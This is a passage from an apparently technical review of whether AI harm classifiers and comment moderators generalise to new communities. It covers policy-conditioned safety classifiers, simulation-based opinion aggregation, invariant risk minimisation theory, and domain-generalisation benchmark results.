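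A written policy can, in principle, describe a community the model has never encountered. Several recent safety classifiers take the policy as input along with the content, so a platform can change their behaviour by editing the policy. Testing them properly requires policies that were absent from training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) runs this kind of test on images, using five policies that divide harmful content into different categories.

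*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 chatbot conversations and 3,000 policies to test whether a model can list exactly the rules that a conversation breaks. The rules apply independently at the first level and interact at the second. In a second-level example, a chatbot tells a user how to use a named person's social-media posts, without the required warning that this is not legal advice. The user has a deadline and an impatient editor, which triggers an exception that waives the warning. But the exception also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until lawyers approve, and the chatbot breaks that requirement instead. The third level rewrites the rules in terms of invented concepts, so that the model can't rely on its prior assumptions about safety.

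| Level | Conversations for which GPT-5.5 found exactly the broken rules |
|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% |
| Interacting rules | 35.3% |
| Unfamiliar concepts | 12.9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 systems that Zhang and colleagues tested in June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The scoring is also strict. The policies contain about 21 rules on average, so a model that judged each rule independently with 97% accuracy would get the whole list right only about 53% of the time. The drop between levels is more informative than the absolute scores. It suggests that a model reads a policy less reliably when it departs from familiar ideas of harm, as a new community's policy may.

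When a classifier reads the policy as part of its input, a change of standard becomes a change of input. This is progress, but it moves part of the problem to whoever writes the policy. A small or new community may have no written policy, and a rule against "harassment" leaves the model to infer what members would count as harassment. A classifier that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a policy that permits abuse, so it can be robust in applying the given standard without avoiding harm.

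### Restricting the claim to physical harms

Advocates of invariance could also limit their claim to harms such as poisoning, which fit their assumptions better than any other harms a chatbot might have to recognise. A paracetamol overdose damages the liver regardless of what forum members think about it. Because the mechanism is biological, data from several hospitals could help to reveal it, and replacing the raters wouldn't change it.

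Even physical harms, such as drug overdoses, don't perfectly fit the idea of a fixed mechanism. The dangerous dose of a drug can depend on body weight, alcohol use and existing liver disease. If the data omit these, the relation between dose and injury will differ between populations even though the biology is the same. A chatbot's answer also injures someone only if a person acts on it. The same sentence about a lethal dose can help a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, or someone who is planning a murder. In a new community, a model might predict the drug's effects correctly but be wrong about who is asking and why. People can also agree that an activity causes injuries and still disagree about whether to allow it, as they do with boxing.

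A broader version of this reply would keep every judgment that communities share, whether or not the harm is physical. On the two invented forums, that means deleting only threats. The rule works equally well on both, but it catches only 46% of the comments that A's raters consider toxic and 22% of those that B's raters do.

The shared part may be larger in practice. Members and outsiders agreed on 72.5% of the posts in Suvarna and colleagues' study, and the policy revision at Xiaohongshu left 80% of the labels unchanged. This much agreement counts against the strongest form of the objection, that nothing about social harm carries over from one place to another. But both figures come from communities or policies that researchers had already compared, so a developer can't use them to tell which judgments the next community will share.

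### Questions that may have no single answer

Lopez-Paz accepts that invariance has limits here. For factual questions, he suggests asking a language model to answer from several perspectives and keeping only what the answers share. For example, the model might answer a question about symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. For normative questions, which concern what people ought to do, he writes that "no single objective core exists". He also warns that comparing too many perspectives can leave an empty answer. The two forums illustrate this, since comparing them leaves only the verdicts on threats and ordinary comments.

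He doesn't argue for the claim about normative questions, and disagreement alone can't establish it, because people disagree about facts too. Nozick's account of objectivity lends the claim some support. Nozick includes agreement between observers and independence from what they believe or want among the marks of an objective fact, and toxicity ratings do poorly on both. A philosopher who believes in objective moral facts could answer that some raters perceive harm more accurately than others, and that those with racist beliefs are simply mistaken. That may well be true, but a training algorithm has only the ratings, so somebody has to decide whose ratings to trust before it can search for what is invariant in them.

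For such questions, Lopez-Paz points to an alternative called *simulation-augmented generation*, or SAGE, which Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*. They argue that when a question has no correct answer, the main danger is that a model will steer users towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. A model that uses SAGE chooses a relevant population, which the user may be able to adjust, and asks simulated members for their opinions. It combines these into a reply and discloses whom it consulted. If asked whether a country should have compulsory military service, for example, it might report both the need for defence and the years that young people would give up. SAGE is meant to preserve the differences between these opinions, which invariance would discard.

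In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) work out how few people a model needs to simulate, since it can't simulate a whole country for every question. They imagine creating about 1,000 simulated people to represent millions, then consulting perhaps ten of them on each question. Their fairness standard entitles every group to representation in proportion to its size. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 would all rate the same unchosen answer at least 8 out of 10, then at least three of the ten chosen answers must be rated 8 or higher by someone in that group.

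The selection procedure resembles an auction. Each of the 1,000 simulated people starts with one unit of money, and each of the ten places costs 100 units. At first, people count as approving only the answers they like most, and the procedure gradually includes answers they like less. As soon as the people who approve of an answer have 100 units left between them, they buy it a place. A large majority can't fill all ten places because it runs out of money.

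Kraiczy and colleagues prove that, if people's preferences have a certain mathematical structure, the number of simulated people has to grow only with the logarithm of the population. On political questions and personal dilemmas from Reddit, their method represented opinions more fairly than random selection or standard clustering. However, the experiments measured fairness to the simulated people. How well the method represents real people depends on how closely the simulations match them, which is hardest to check for communities the developer has little data about.

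SAGE also suits a chatbot better than a moderator, because a moderator has to either delete a comment or leave it up. A chatbot can tell a user that 70% of a community objects to a slur and explain why the other 30% doesn't.

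## Whether the invariant mechanism can be identified from the data available

If raters on every forum apply the same standard, there is a fixed mechanism to learn, but training still has to distinguish it from other rules that look just as stable on the forums in the data. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which only one set of predictors has the same relation to the label in every environment. Leaving out a true predictor must make that relation differ between environments, and so must adding a spurious one. Spurious predictors must also be unable to compensate exactly for a missing true one. Whether these conditions hold depends on how many environments the developer has and how they differ.

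### Ten forums and fifty misleading cues

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work this out for a simple model. The label y is +1 for a toxic comment and −1 for a harmless one. Each comment has two groups of hidden features:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²)

The invariant features z_c, such as hostility, have mean μ_c in toxic comments and −μ_c in harmless ones on every forum. The environmental features z_e follow the same pattern, but their mean μ_e and noise variance σ_e² differ between forums. The program receives only x = f(z_c, z_e), which mixes the two sets of features. It has unlimited examples from each forum, so no failure can be due to a shortage of comments.

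If the mixing function f is linear and there are more training forums than environmental dimensions, then, apart from rare coincidences, any useful linear representation that meets the constraint of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't use the environmental features. If f is linear but the forums don't outnumber the environmental dimensions, some representation meets the constraint while using those features, and IRM selects it over the true invariant predictor because it has a lower error.

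An invented example with two forums and two misleading cues shows how this happens. The table gives each cue's average score in toxic comments. Harmless comments have the opposite averages, and each cue has a noise variance of 1.

| | Capital letters | Exclamation marks | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A (training) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Forum B (training) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forum C (new) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

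Neither cue is stable, but their sum has exactly the same relation to toxicity on A and B. If hostility has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and half the comments are toxic, a rule based on hostility alone is right 84% of the time on all three forums. The best rule that combines hostility with the sum is right 99% of the time on A and B and meets IRM's constraint. But on forum C, where people use capitals and exclamation marks to be friendly, that rule is right only 20% of the time. Adding C to the training data would solve the problem, because no weighted combination of the two cues is informative and stable on all three forums.

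With ten forums and fifty cues, many more such accidents are possible. If the noise is the same everywhere, a combination of cues looks stable when its average matches across the ten forums. This gives nine equations in fifty unknown weights, so 41 independent combinations pass. Each extra forum generally removes one of them, so the developer would need 51 forums to rule them all out. Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier theorem required slightly more, but it didn't cover cases with fewer. In practice, nobody knows how many independent misleading cues a comment contains, so the developer can't tell whether ten forums are enough.

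### Invariance that stops at the edge of the training data

When the mixing function is not linear, counting forums no longer helps us determine whether the invariant mechanism can be identified. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features near the averages of the training forums, where almost all the training comments lie, and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, barely penalises this model, because the penalty is an average over training comments and very few of them fall outside the regions where the model uses only the invariant features.

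Their formulas imply that, with fifty environmental dimensions and ten forums, one such model matches the invariant predictor on at least 99.8% of the training comments. It matches ordinary training on at least 99% of comments from a new forum if that forum's average is about four times as far from each training forum's average as a typical comment is from the average of its own forum. If the misleading cues are also strongly reversed in the new forum, the model can be wrong on more than 96% of comments there.

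The theorem proves that such a model exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training a neural network will find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorise them. Still, the theorem means that a low penalty doesn't guarantee invariance on an unfamiliar forum. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training forums covered the whole range of possible forums, they would expect ordinary training to do just as well. Their results also apply to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on differences in error between environments.

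### What IRMv1 leaves out

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which remains even with unlimited forums and comments. Their example has two yes-or-no cues, which for the moderator could be whether a comment is an attack and whether it mentions the group. The first cue matches the comment's label 90% of the time on every forum. The second matches it 80% of the time on one training forum, 75% on the other and 10% on a new one.

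A predictor outputs a score between −1 and 1. By symmetry, only two numbers matter: the score a for an attack that mentions the group, and the score b for an attack that doesn't. Harmless comments get the same scores with the sign reversed. At full strength, IRMv1 requires that no rescaling of the scores would reduce the squared error on any forum. If the mention fails to match the label with probability β, this means

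(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

If the equation holds for two values of β, it holds for all of them, and it then splits in two:

0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b and 0.8(a² − b²) = a − b

One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores the mention, as intended. The right-hand equation also holds whenever a + b = 1.25, which leads to a second solution, a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. This second rule depends heavily on the mention, yet it passes IRMv1's test on every possible forum, and IRMv1 selects it because it has a lower training error.

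| Average loss | Ordinary training | IRM | IRMv1 at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training forum | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training forum | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| New forum | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The rule does not satisfy full IRM because full IRM allows any change to the final classifier, not just a rescaling. The rule's four scores are all different, so they show whether a comment mentions the group, and a classifier retrained on each forum would use them differently.

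All three predictors in the table make the same yes-or-no decisions, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. That difference can still matter to a platform that deletes a comment only when its score is high. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the same structure, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training. IRMv1 was clearly better on the original Colored MNIST.

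If two predictors are both invariant, full IRM picks the one with the lower training error, which may do worse in other environments. It is also fragile when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues took an example that IRM solves and changed the cues' error rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. After that change, only the rule that always outputs zero satisfied even the weaker rescaling condition, applied strictly. A softer penalty avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

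They also show that if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities vary smoothly enough from one environment to the next, almost any two environments are enough to identify the representations that are invariant in the full sense. This is compatible with needing 51 forums in the earlier model, where the weights on continuous features can be adjusted until an accidental match appears. Such a match is unlikely with a finite set of inputs, because they can be grouped in only finitely many ways.

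### Keeping as little information as possible

Another failure occurs when the invariant features determine the label completely. Suppose a comment is toxic exactly when it is an attack, and no training comment mentions the group more than once. Consider a rule that flags a comment if

attack + 0.5 × number of mentions ≥ 0.75

where attack is 1 or 0. The rule makes no mistakes on any training forum, however often attacks and mentions occur together there. IRM has no reason to reject it, since retraining can't improve on zero errors. On a new forum, the rule flags a harmless comment that mentions the group twice. More training forums wouldn't help unless some of them contained comments like that.

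Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study this kind of case and add an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information the representation keeps. If half the comments are attacks and the mention accompanies an attack 90% of the time, recording both features takes about 1.47 bits per comment. Recording only the attack takes 1 bit and still gives perfect predictions, so the penalty removes the mention from the representation.

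Compression alone can lead a model to use the wrong features when the invariant features leave some uncertainty about the label. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on two features together, plus noise, while a single effect of the label predicts it better in training. The bottleneck penalty favours the effect because it takes less information to record. An invariance penalty can exclude the effect because its reliability varies between environments, so Ahuja and colleagues combine the two penalties.

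Their experiments only partly support combining the bottleneck with the invariance penalty. In one synthetic test, the invariant features determine the label. With three environments, ordinary training had an error of 42% and IRM 45%, while the bottleneck had no errors with or without the penalty. With six environments, the bottleneck alone had an error of 2%, but the combined method's error rose to 43%, which makes it hard to rely on.

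Ahuja and colleagues also prove a limit on every method for linear classification of this kind. Suppose the training data contain only blatant attacks and plainly friendly remarks. Many dividing lines fit these data equally well but classify the sarcastic comments in between differently, so no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error on a forum where such comments appear. Such a guarantee requires *overlap*, meaning that the invariant features take only values in the new environment that they already took in training. If the misleading cues, and their combinations with the invariant features, also stay within the range seen in training, ordinary training succeeds in this model too.

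### How different the environments must be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much environments differ instead of simply counting them. They compare comments that have the same invariant features, for example the same level of hostility. For each spurious feature j, Δⱼ is the gap between its highest and lowest average across environments. The diversity of the environments is then

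γ = √E[maxⱼ Δⱼ²]

where E averages over the invariant features. If equally hostile comments mention the group 30% of the time on one forum and 10% on another, and no other gap is larger, γ is 0.2.

In a linear model in which the label influences the spurious features differently in each environment, the number of examples needed from each environment has a threshold:

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|𝓔| γ²)

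Here d is the number of dimensions, k is how many are invariant, |𝓔| is the number of environments, and C depends on the noise and other properties of the data. With fewer than n*/2 examples per environment, every method fails badly in some cases. With more than 2n*, a suitable method's error shrinks steadily as the data grow. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples required, and no amount of data is enough if the spurious relationships are identical in every environment.

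To be diverse in the sense the theorem requires, the forums must differ in every spurious direction, so a single large gap isn't enough. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments. With fifty spurious dimensions that is 51, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer may be enough if the spurious features vary in a more limited way, but this theorem doesn't cover such cases.

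They also show that finding the invariant features may be infeasible even when the data determine them uniquely. Suppose ten features out of 1,000 matter in combination, and no simple statistic reveals which ten. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, too many for any computer to try. Zhou and colleagues construct problems of this kind with as few as two environments. They prove that any efficient algorithm for recovering the invariant direction would also solve a search problem that they assume is hard.

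The result depends heavily on that assumption. A well-known puzzle about finding a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network motivates it. Many researchers believe this puzzle has no efficient solution in the relevant range, but Zhou and colleagues say they have not derived their assumption from it. The result also concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for real comments. In a small test with four invariant features out of twenty, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best efficient method using up to 27 times fewer examples.

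The invariant mechanism is easier to identify when the misleading cues' correlation with the label clearly changes between environments and the invariant features' correlation doesn't. Zhou and colleagues suggest computing the range of these correlations before blaming a training method for failing. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, IRM's accuracy on the worst subgroup was 74% in their low-diversity setting and 86% in their high-diversity one. But the high-diversity setting also removed the shared link between birds and backgrounds, which makes the task easier for any method. Ordinary training improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

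### When two extra environments are enough

Montagna and Locatello (2026) are far more optimistic. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, they prove that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the whole causal graph, for any number of variables and however nonlinear the mechanisms. The proof requires the mechanisms to stay the same across environments while the noise entering each of them changes.

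Suppose hostility X₁ influences the number of complaints X₂, but the developer doesn't know the direction of the arrow. Let p⁰, p¹ and p² be the probability densities of the data in the three environments. For complaints, the method computes the ratio

R₂ = ∂/∂x₂ [log p⁰(x) − log p¹(x)] ÷ ∂/∂x₂ [log p⁰(x) − log p²(x)]

Each subtraction removes a term that depends only on the mechanism, because the mechanism is the same in all environments. Each difference still contains a factor that describes how complaints respond to their own noise, but this factor is the same in both differences, so the division cancels it. R₂ then depends only on the noise in complaints and is statistically independent of hostility. The corresponding ratio for hostility depends on both noise terms, so it is not independent of complaints. The developer can conclude that complaints come last in the causal order, remove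 them, and repeat the procedure on the remaining variables.

This doesn't contradict the need for 51 forums, because Montagna and Locatello assume that the developer has already measured the causal variables. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the program receives only a mixture of them. The same is true of a moderator that takes raw text as input, unless someone first builds reliable measurements of hostility, mentions and the other causal variables.

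The theorem also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection of which examples enter the data. Every variable's noise, including the label's, must change between environments, whereas invariant causal prediction requires the label's noise to stay the same. Given a variable's causes, each value of its noise must also produce a different value of the variable. A yes-or-no toxicity label can't satisfy this, though an average rating on a fine scale might come close.

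Under the same assumptions, with three environments we can also work out what would have happened to a particular individual under a different action, which would be enough to calculate counterfactual harm. But the theorem doesn't cover the example of two treatments with equal recovery rates, because we can't infer a patient's individual noise from an outcome that is only "recovered" or "died".

So far the evidence comes only from simulations. With 3,000 observations per environment, the method made few errors in ordering three variables. With twenty variables, about 30% of the causal arrows on average were incompatible with the order it found. Competing methods did no better than guessing, but they were designed for data from a single environment. Montagna and Locatello present their algorithm as a check on the theory, not as a tool ready for use.

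### Naming the misleading cue

A developer who already suspects a particular cue may not need several environments. Veitch and colleagues define a predictor f as *counterfactually invariant* to a cue Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A moderator that is invariant to mentions of a group gives "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" the same score. Nobody observes both versions of most comments, so training instead matches the distributions of scores with and without the mention, overall or within each label depending on the causal direction.

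Matching distributions is weaker than counterfactual invariance, because changing the mention could raise some scores and lower others without affecting the overall distribution. Matching still worked fairly well in experiments. Veitch and colleagues took Amazon reviews and changed common words such as "the" according to a random cue that was correlated with the star rating. Changing the cue altered 1.4% of predictions from a model with the appropriate penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the wrong penalty. In a task with unaltered reviews where the label came first, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to the cue.

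This approach gives the predictor with the best worst-case performance only if the cue is purely spurious and the data have overlap, which here means that both toxic and harmless comments occur with and without the cue. If the cue is part of what makes a comment toxic, as a slur can be, the approach discards useful information.

### When the label comes first

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) considers developers who know which environment each example came from but not which cues are misleading. It finds that whether IRM can help them depends on the causal structure.

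IRM is suitable as it stands if the stable features are the causes of the label and the developer wants to ignore the label's effects, as in the three-variable example that motivated it. An anti-causal task, in which the label produces the text, requires a correction. Suppose a platform defines toxicity by the writer's intention, and a certain phrase is five times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones on every forum. If 10% of comments are toxic on forum A and 40% on forum B, Bayes' rule gives the following:

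| | Forum A | Forum B | Either forum, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that are toxic | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that a comment with the phrase is toxic | 36% | 77% | 83% |

Writers use the phrase in the same way on both forums, but the best prediction differs between the forums, so IRM's constraint fails. Weighting each example by P₀(Y)/Pₑ(Y), the label's frequency in a common reference population divided by its frequency on forum e, corrects this. Wang and Veitch report that researchers who use IRM often rebalance the labels this way without saying so. They argue that the rebalancing is more than a technical convenience because it changes the causal structure the method assumes.

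In the remaining case, an unmeasured factor influences both the misleading cues and the label directly. For example, a forum's culture may affect both how people write and how its raters judge. Removing every misleading cue then guarantees nothing about new forums, because the relation between the remaining features and the label can also differ between forums. A guarantee needs further assumptions, such as that the culture adds the same amount to every rating.

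### Forums without labels

Many datasets don't record where each comment came from. A program could try to sort the comments into environments itself, but the pooled data may fit several incompatible answers. Suppose that half the comments are toxic, and that two cues each match the label 80% of the time, independently of each other. Two equally large forums could produce this in either of the following ways:

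| | Cue 1 matches the label on A and B | Cue 2 matches the label on A and B | Stable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | 80%, 80% | 90%, 70% | Cue 1 |
| Possibility 2 | 90%, 70% | 80%, 80% | Cue 2 |

In both cases, the two cues are right together in 64% of the pooled comments, and every other combination of right and wrong cues is as common in one case as in the other. Even with unlimited data, we could not tell which cue is stable, so no algorithm can recover the true environments without further information.

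One workaround is to train an ordinary model first, then group the examples by whether it classifies them correctly. The cue the model relies on will be more reliable in one group than the other, so an invariance method will discard it. This helps if the ordinary model relies mainly on a misleading cue, as it does with colour in the original Colored MNIST. In Kamath and colleagues' version, shape is the better predictor, so the same procedure would tend to discard shape. The procedure also uses the label to form the groups, which invariant causal prediction does not allow.

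It is safer to split the comments by date, username or link to the original discussion, because these don't depend on the label. The misleading cues still have to behave differently across the resulting environments. Splitting one forum's comments by day of the week, for example, would probably produce seven nearly identical environments.

### What a developer can check

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conditions that are necessary for success in new environments from those that are sufficient. One necessary condition is that the model predicts as well as possible in every training environment, which a developer can at least test. The sufficient conditions that Vuong and colleagues identify also require something that a few environments can't confirm, such as training data that cover every combination of causal and misleading features. They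 add that methods aimed at a sufficient condition can violate a necessary one, for example by discarding information about the true causes.

Similarly, the comment moderator's developer can test some assumptions on the existing forums but has to accept others without testing them.

| Assumption | What it means for the comment moderator | Whether the developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| All causes observed | The data contain everything that affects the rating, including who wrote the comment and to whom | Only partly. If no set of features has a stable relation to the label, something may be missing, but finding a stable set doesn't prove that nothing is |
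| No hidden confounding | No unrecorded factor, such as a forum's culture, affects both the wording and the ratings | Not from comments and labels alone. Assigning raters to comments at random removes confounding that comes from who rates what |
| Untouched label mechanism | Raters on a new forum would judge the same comment in the same context as before | Yes for existing forums, by giving the same comments to raters from each. For a new forum, only after collecting labels there |
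| Diverse environments | Each misleading cue, and each combination of cues, relates differently to toxicity on at least some forums | Yes for measured cues, by comparing their correlations with the label on each forum. No for cues that nobody has thought to measure |
| Overlap | The training data already include the kinds of comments that the new forum will contain, such as harmless mentions and attacks without mentions | Partly. Counts reveal gaps for measured cues, and unlabelled comments from the new forum can reveal unfamiliar wording, but future comments may still differ |

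## How invariance methods compare with ordinary training on natural shifts

Developers cannot check several of these assumptions, so they need to know how invariance methods perform on data that wasn't designed to suit them. In Colored MNIST and most of the simulations described so far, the experimenter created the shift. Natural shifts arise when a model trained in one hospital, forest or region is used in another. The large comparisons published up to 2024 mostly did not favor invariance methods over ordinary training. Since then, researchers have argued about whether those comparisons included the kind of shift that these methods address.

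### Fourteen methods with the same tuning budget

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for training on several environments and predicting in a new one, a task called *domain generalisation*. For years they compared these methods using different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a test suite, to compare fourteen methods under identical conditions. These included ordinary training, REx and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method both authors had helped invent.

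DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits are artificial, and the other five consist of real images. In PACS, a model might learn to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. In Terra Incognita, it learns to identify animals in images from three camera traps and is tested on images from a fourth.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated each environment in turn as the unseen one. For every method and unseen environment, they trained models with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty, and kept the best model. They repeated the entire study twice with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

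Ordinary training averaged 66.6% across the seven datasets, REx 65.6% and IRM 65.4%. CORAL, which makes the features' means and covariances match across environments, scored highest at 67.5%. No method's lead over ordinary training was statistically significant. IRM's deficit came mostly from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ordinary training scored 40.9%. On the other six datasets, the averages for IRM and ordinary training were within 0.3 points of each other.

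A better network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ordinary training's score by nearly four points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the specialised methods can be made to behave like ordinary training, for example by setting their penalty to zero, so matching its score is weak evidence that the penalty helps.

### Choosing settings without test data

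A developer has to choose the weight of IRM's penalty before seeing the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings. The first holds out a fifth of the examples from every training environment and picks the model that is most accurate on them. The second holds out each training environment in turn. The third uses examples from the test environment, which would be cheating in practice but shows what a perfect choice might achieve.

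| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST: ordinary training | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ordinary training | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples kept back from the training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Examples from the test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 66.9% |

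IRM has a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when the developer can look at the test environment. Colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in the three environments, and shape matches it in 75% of the images in each. If the 10% environment is the unseen one, a model that follows colour is right on 85% of held-out examples from the other two, and a model that follows shape is right on 75%. A developer who picks the more accurate model therefore picks the one that follows colour, which is wrong on 90% of the images in the unseen environment. Even if one of IRM's 20 combinations of settings has produced a model that follows shape, the developer won't select it.

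When the 10% environment is in the training data, colour is right only about half the time overall, so ordinary training alone leads the model to rely on shape. The best possible average for ordinary training over the three tests is therefore (10 + 75 + 75)/3, or 53%, close to the 51.5% it achieved.

Holding out whole environments can backfire when there are so few of them, although it seems more sensible because it imitates the real problem. If the training environments are the 80% and 10% ones, a model that learns the colour cue from either does very badly on the other. A model that guesses at random scores higher than either of these, so this procedure selects it. Following colour in one test and guessing in the other two gives an average of (10 + 50 + 50)/3, or 36.7%, which is exactly ordinary training's score.

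A platform would have the same problem. It would naturally release the version of its moderator that was most accurate on held-back comments from its existing forums, which favours versions that rely on any cue that works on those forums. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings.

They also report that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection procedure. But their figures show CORAL ahead by 1.8 points when models are selected by holding out each training environment in turn. This isn't evidence for invariance methods, because CORAL doesn't look for a stable relation between features and label.

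Later work questioned other parts of the set-up. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends using several test environments and avoiding networks already trained on labelled images, so that the scores measure performance on unfamiliar data more precisely. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute the disappointing results to having too few training environments. Four of DomainBed's seven datasets have only four environments each, which leaves three for training, while the linear model with fifty misleading cues needed 51. If this explanation is right, a developer with only ten forums could also have too few environments for these methods to work.

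### Hospitals, schools and surveys

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model must find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital not included in its training data. Another contains online comments, which the next section covers. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) cites WILDS and DomainBed as evidence that many domain generalisation methods don't consistently beat ordinary training when researchers choose the settings fairly.

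Results on images and text might not carry over to tables, because a program has to extract its own features from images and text, whereas each column of a table already has a meaning. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods, including IRM and REx, on tables. The methods had to answer 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. No method consistently outperformed the standard ones. Some of the methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy in the new environment, but this was because they were less accurate in the old one.

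The loss in accuracy varied widely between tasks. A standard model's accuracy fell by about 34 percentage points when it predicted whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly, and by about one point when it predicted incomes in a new region. Accuracy in the old environment and how much the label's frequency had changed together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in new environments. Methods designed to handle changes in label frequency didn't reduce the loss.

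### Giving the model the causes

When IRM loses such a comparison, its supporters can argue that it failed to find the causes, which leaves open whether knowing them would have helped. Nastl and Hardt (2024) addressed this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* by choosing the causes themselves. Their 16 tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from Gardner and colleagues' benchmark, and the other two involve predicting poverty and the use of medical services.

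They sorted the features of every task with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. For a model that predicts whether someone has diabetes, tested on people of a different race from those in training, the groups look like this:

| Group | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It almost certainly affects the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for | Sex, education, marital status, past smoking |
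| Arguably causal | It is causal, or plausibly affects the outcome, even if the outcome also affects it | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

Both the strict and the generous list matter because the theory requires all the direct causes of the outcome. The strict list probably omits some, since it contains only four of the 25 features for diabetes and eight of the 54 for voting.

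Nastl and Hardt then trained the same range of models on each list and on all the features together. They tuned every method with 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy in the familiar environments, without using data from the new one. They trained about 42,000 models for the main experiments.

| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in both familiar and new environments, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
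| The generous list did at least as well as the strict one, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Models using the strict list did little more than predict the commoner outcome | 7 of 16 |
| All features led to a significantly smaller drop in accuracy than the strict list | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |

The strict list had a clearly smaller drop in accuracy than all the features on only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there it did so by predicting the more common outcome for nearly everybody. This is more surprising than the strict list's lower accuracy, because advocates of invariance would expect a predictor with fewer cues to be less accurate but to lose less accuracy when conditions change. Where harm is rare, a harm detector that worked this way would be stable but would detect almost no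 harm. The conclusions were the same when Nastl and Hardt used balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common outcomes equal weight.

The results for features that are effects of the outcome are harder to reconcile with the idea that only causal features remain useful in new environments. By themselves, these features predicted no better than a constant prediction in familiar environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding them to the causal features helped every time. This fits Zuo and Wang's argument that a non-causal feature can substitute for a missing cause, though Nastl and Hardt's experiments don't isolate that explanation.

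### Algorithms and robustness checks

Eight of the tasks had at least two training environments with enough data for IRM, REx and three related methods. None of these methods improved on a standard model trained on the generous list. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on the strict and generous lists, and on three tasks IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of one of these models. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found something close to the causal features, or may have been poor predictors that happened to score about the same.

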